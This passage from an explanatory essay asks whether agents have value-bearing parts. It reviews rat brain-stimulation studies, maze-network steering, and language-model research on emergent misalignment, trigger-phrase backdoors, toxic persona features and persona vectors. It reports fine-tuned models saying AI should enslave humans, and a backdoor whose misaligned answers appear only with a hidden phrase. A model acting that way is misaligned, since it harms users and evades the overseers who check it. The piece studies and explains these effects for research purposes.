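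"Wanting" and "liking" aren't obviously sub-agents either. "Liking" is a reaction to an outcome, and these experiments give no evidence that it makes plans or competes for control. Attraction to the rod and learned fear of it are more plausible candidates. Warlow and colleagues saw rats briefly hold back a paw, apparently to avoid a shock, before touching the rod. But a single agent weighing a strong attraction against the memory of pain might hesitate in the same way.

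### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Artificial networks make such experiments easier because researchers can read and change every number inside them. An early example is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which examined a small network trained to guide a simulated mouse to cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere in later tests, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner, so the network seemed to have learned two goals.

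The researchers identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese. A channel is a grid of numbers that the network calculates from its view of the maze. They could send the mouse towards a square with no cheese by changing these numbers. They measured success by a normalised probability that the mouse would follow the path to the chosen square. Averaged over every square in mazes 13 squares wide, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also have tracked cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

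The edit redirected the mouse but may not have changed what the network valued. A false signal about where the cheese is resembles a change in beliefs, like part B's mistake about whether attempting X would produce Z. An observer who saw only the mouse might think the network now wanted an empty square. The edit's incomplete control over the mouse also matters for experiments that silence circuits. If several circuits serve the same goal, switching off one may leave the goal in place, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the circuit didn't contribute to it.

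### Emergent misalignment

Language models have far more components than the maze network, and researchers usually change these models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. For example, it said AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

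Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. This model didn't become broadly misaligned, so producing insecure code can't be the cause by itself. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase was present. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal, so an observer who didn't know the phrase could have missed the change.

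The effect is stronger in some models than in others. Betley and colleagues found almost none in GPT-4o-mini unless they asked it to answer in the format of code, which is a reason not to treat the effect as a law of fine-tuning. But it isn't confined to one dataset or one company's models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) produced it in Llama-3.3-70B by fine-tuning on risky financial data. The researchers then tried to reverse it by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. They used a pattern for honesty they had extracted from the model before the fine-tuning.

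| Version of the model | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Steered by one method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Steered by another method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than it was originally, but the model still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. The fine-tuning therefore reduced the model's honesty and also changed something else, which the honesty pattern only partly corrected.

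In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked why the damage is greater on some questions than others. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its internal activity as it read each test question. This activity could predict how aligned the model's answers would be after fine-tuning. How far an edit spreads therefore depends partly on how the model was already organised, which may help explain why models react differently. Fine-tuning also shifted activity in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated test questions.

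Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules and found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well and caused less misalignment elsewhere. In 2025, however, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other subjects, by penalising changes to its answers outside medicine. They found that without the penalty, training favoured the broader change.

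### Persona features and persona vectors

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the internal change behind the bad answers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature became much more active after the harmful fine-tuning. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature.

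Increasing the feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in a misaligned model improved the answers. This shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, which a correlation alone could not show. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored its normal behaviour.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) studies named traits, such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and subtracted its average internal activity when avoiding the trait from its average when showing it. The difference is the trait's persona vector. In a network with only two numbers, averages of (3, 1) when showing the trait and (1, 1) when avoiding it would give the vector (2, 0). Adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting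 it weakens the trait. In experiments with two small open models, how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector correlated strongly with how much its behaviour changed.

Training data designed to bring out one trait often strengthened others too, and some datasets with mathematical mistakes made models more evil or sycophantic. Subtracting a trait's vector after training reduced the trait but could also make the model less capable. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterward worked better, apparently because the vector already supplied the shift that training would otherwise have produced.

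### Whether a persona is a part with values

After fine-tuning, a toxic persona influences a model's answers even when nobody has asked the model to play a villain. This distinguishes it from merely imagined characters, such as the politicians in "Utility Engineering", who appeared because they were requested in a prompt.

A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity, and researchers can shift the activity along it by any amount. A part with values would rank outcomes and favour actions that led to those it ranked higher. A persona vector could influence the style and content of many answers without containing such a ranking. It might also be a mixture of several tendencies, as the overlap between traits suggests.

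A change in beliefs could produce the same answers. A language model learns from text by many kinds of writers, and has to infer from context what sort of character is speaking. Fine-tuning on secretly harmful code may have made a malicious assistant seem more likely, and a few hundred good examples may have reversed that change. OpenAI's researchers found that some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which fits this explanation. But quick reversal by itself is weak evidence for it, since the attraction of the shock rod also largely disappeared within a day.

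A researcher could extend the earlier tests by strengthening the toxic persona, measuring how the model ranks outcomes, and checking whether it works harder for those it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect of this kind in ordinary models. The researcher could also block the model's usual way of reaching a highly ranked outcome. If the model looked for another way across different tasks, the persona would be more like a part with a terminal value. If strengthening the persona changed only the tone and content of the model's answers, the persona would be better described as a "direction in behaviour".

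### How the experiments differ from the formal models

In our table, we could change B's value for X from 0 to 2 and leave every other number alone. None of these experimenters could make such a precise change. Stimulating a small area of the amygdala also increased activity in distant regions involved in motivation, and training on insecure code changed answers about quite different subjects. A surprising preference after an experiment may therefore come from a change the experimenter didn't intend.

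The formal models also give a part the same values in every situation, unless someone edits them. In the rat experiments, however, the same stimulation attracted animals to one source of shocks and increased their fear of another. We could give the part a separate value for every combination of object, bodily state and surroundings, but that description would fit almost any behaviour and predict little about new situations.

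Most of the experiments measured approach behavior, simple choices or answers to questions. These measurements can show that the agent as a whole has changed, but as with A and B, distinguishing a change in a part's weight from a change in what it values may require testing that part alone. The maze researchers couldn't fully isolate the circuits that tracked cheese, even though the network was small and they could read every number in it. Nobody yet knows whether a rat's "wanting" or a language model's persona is a separate part that could be tested alone.
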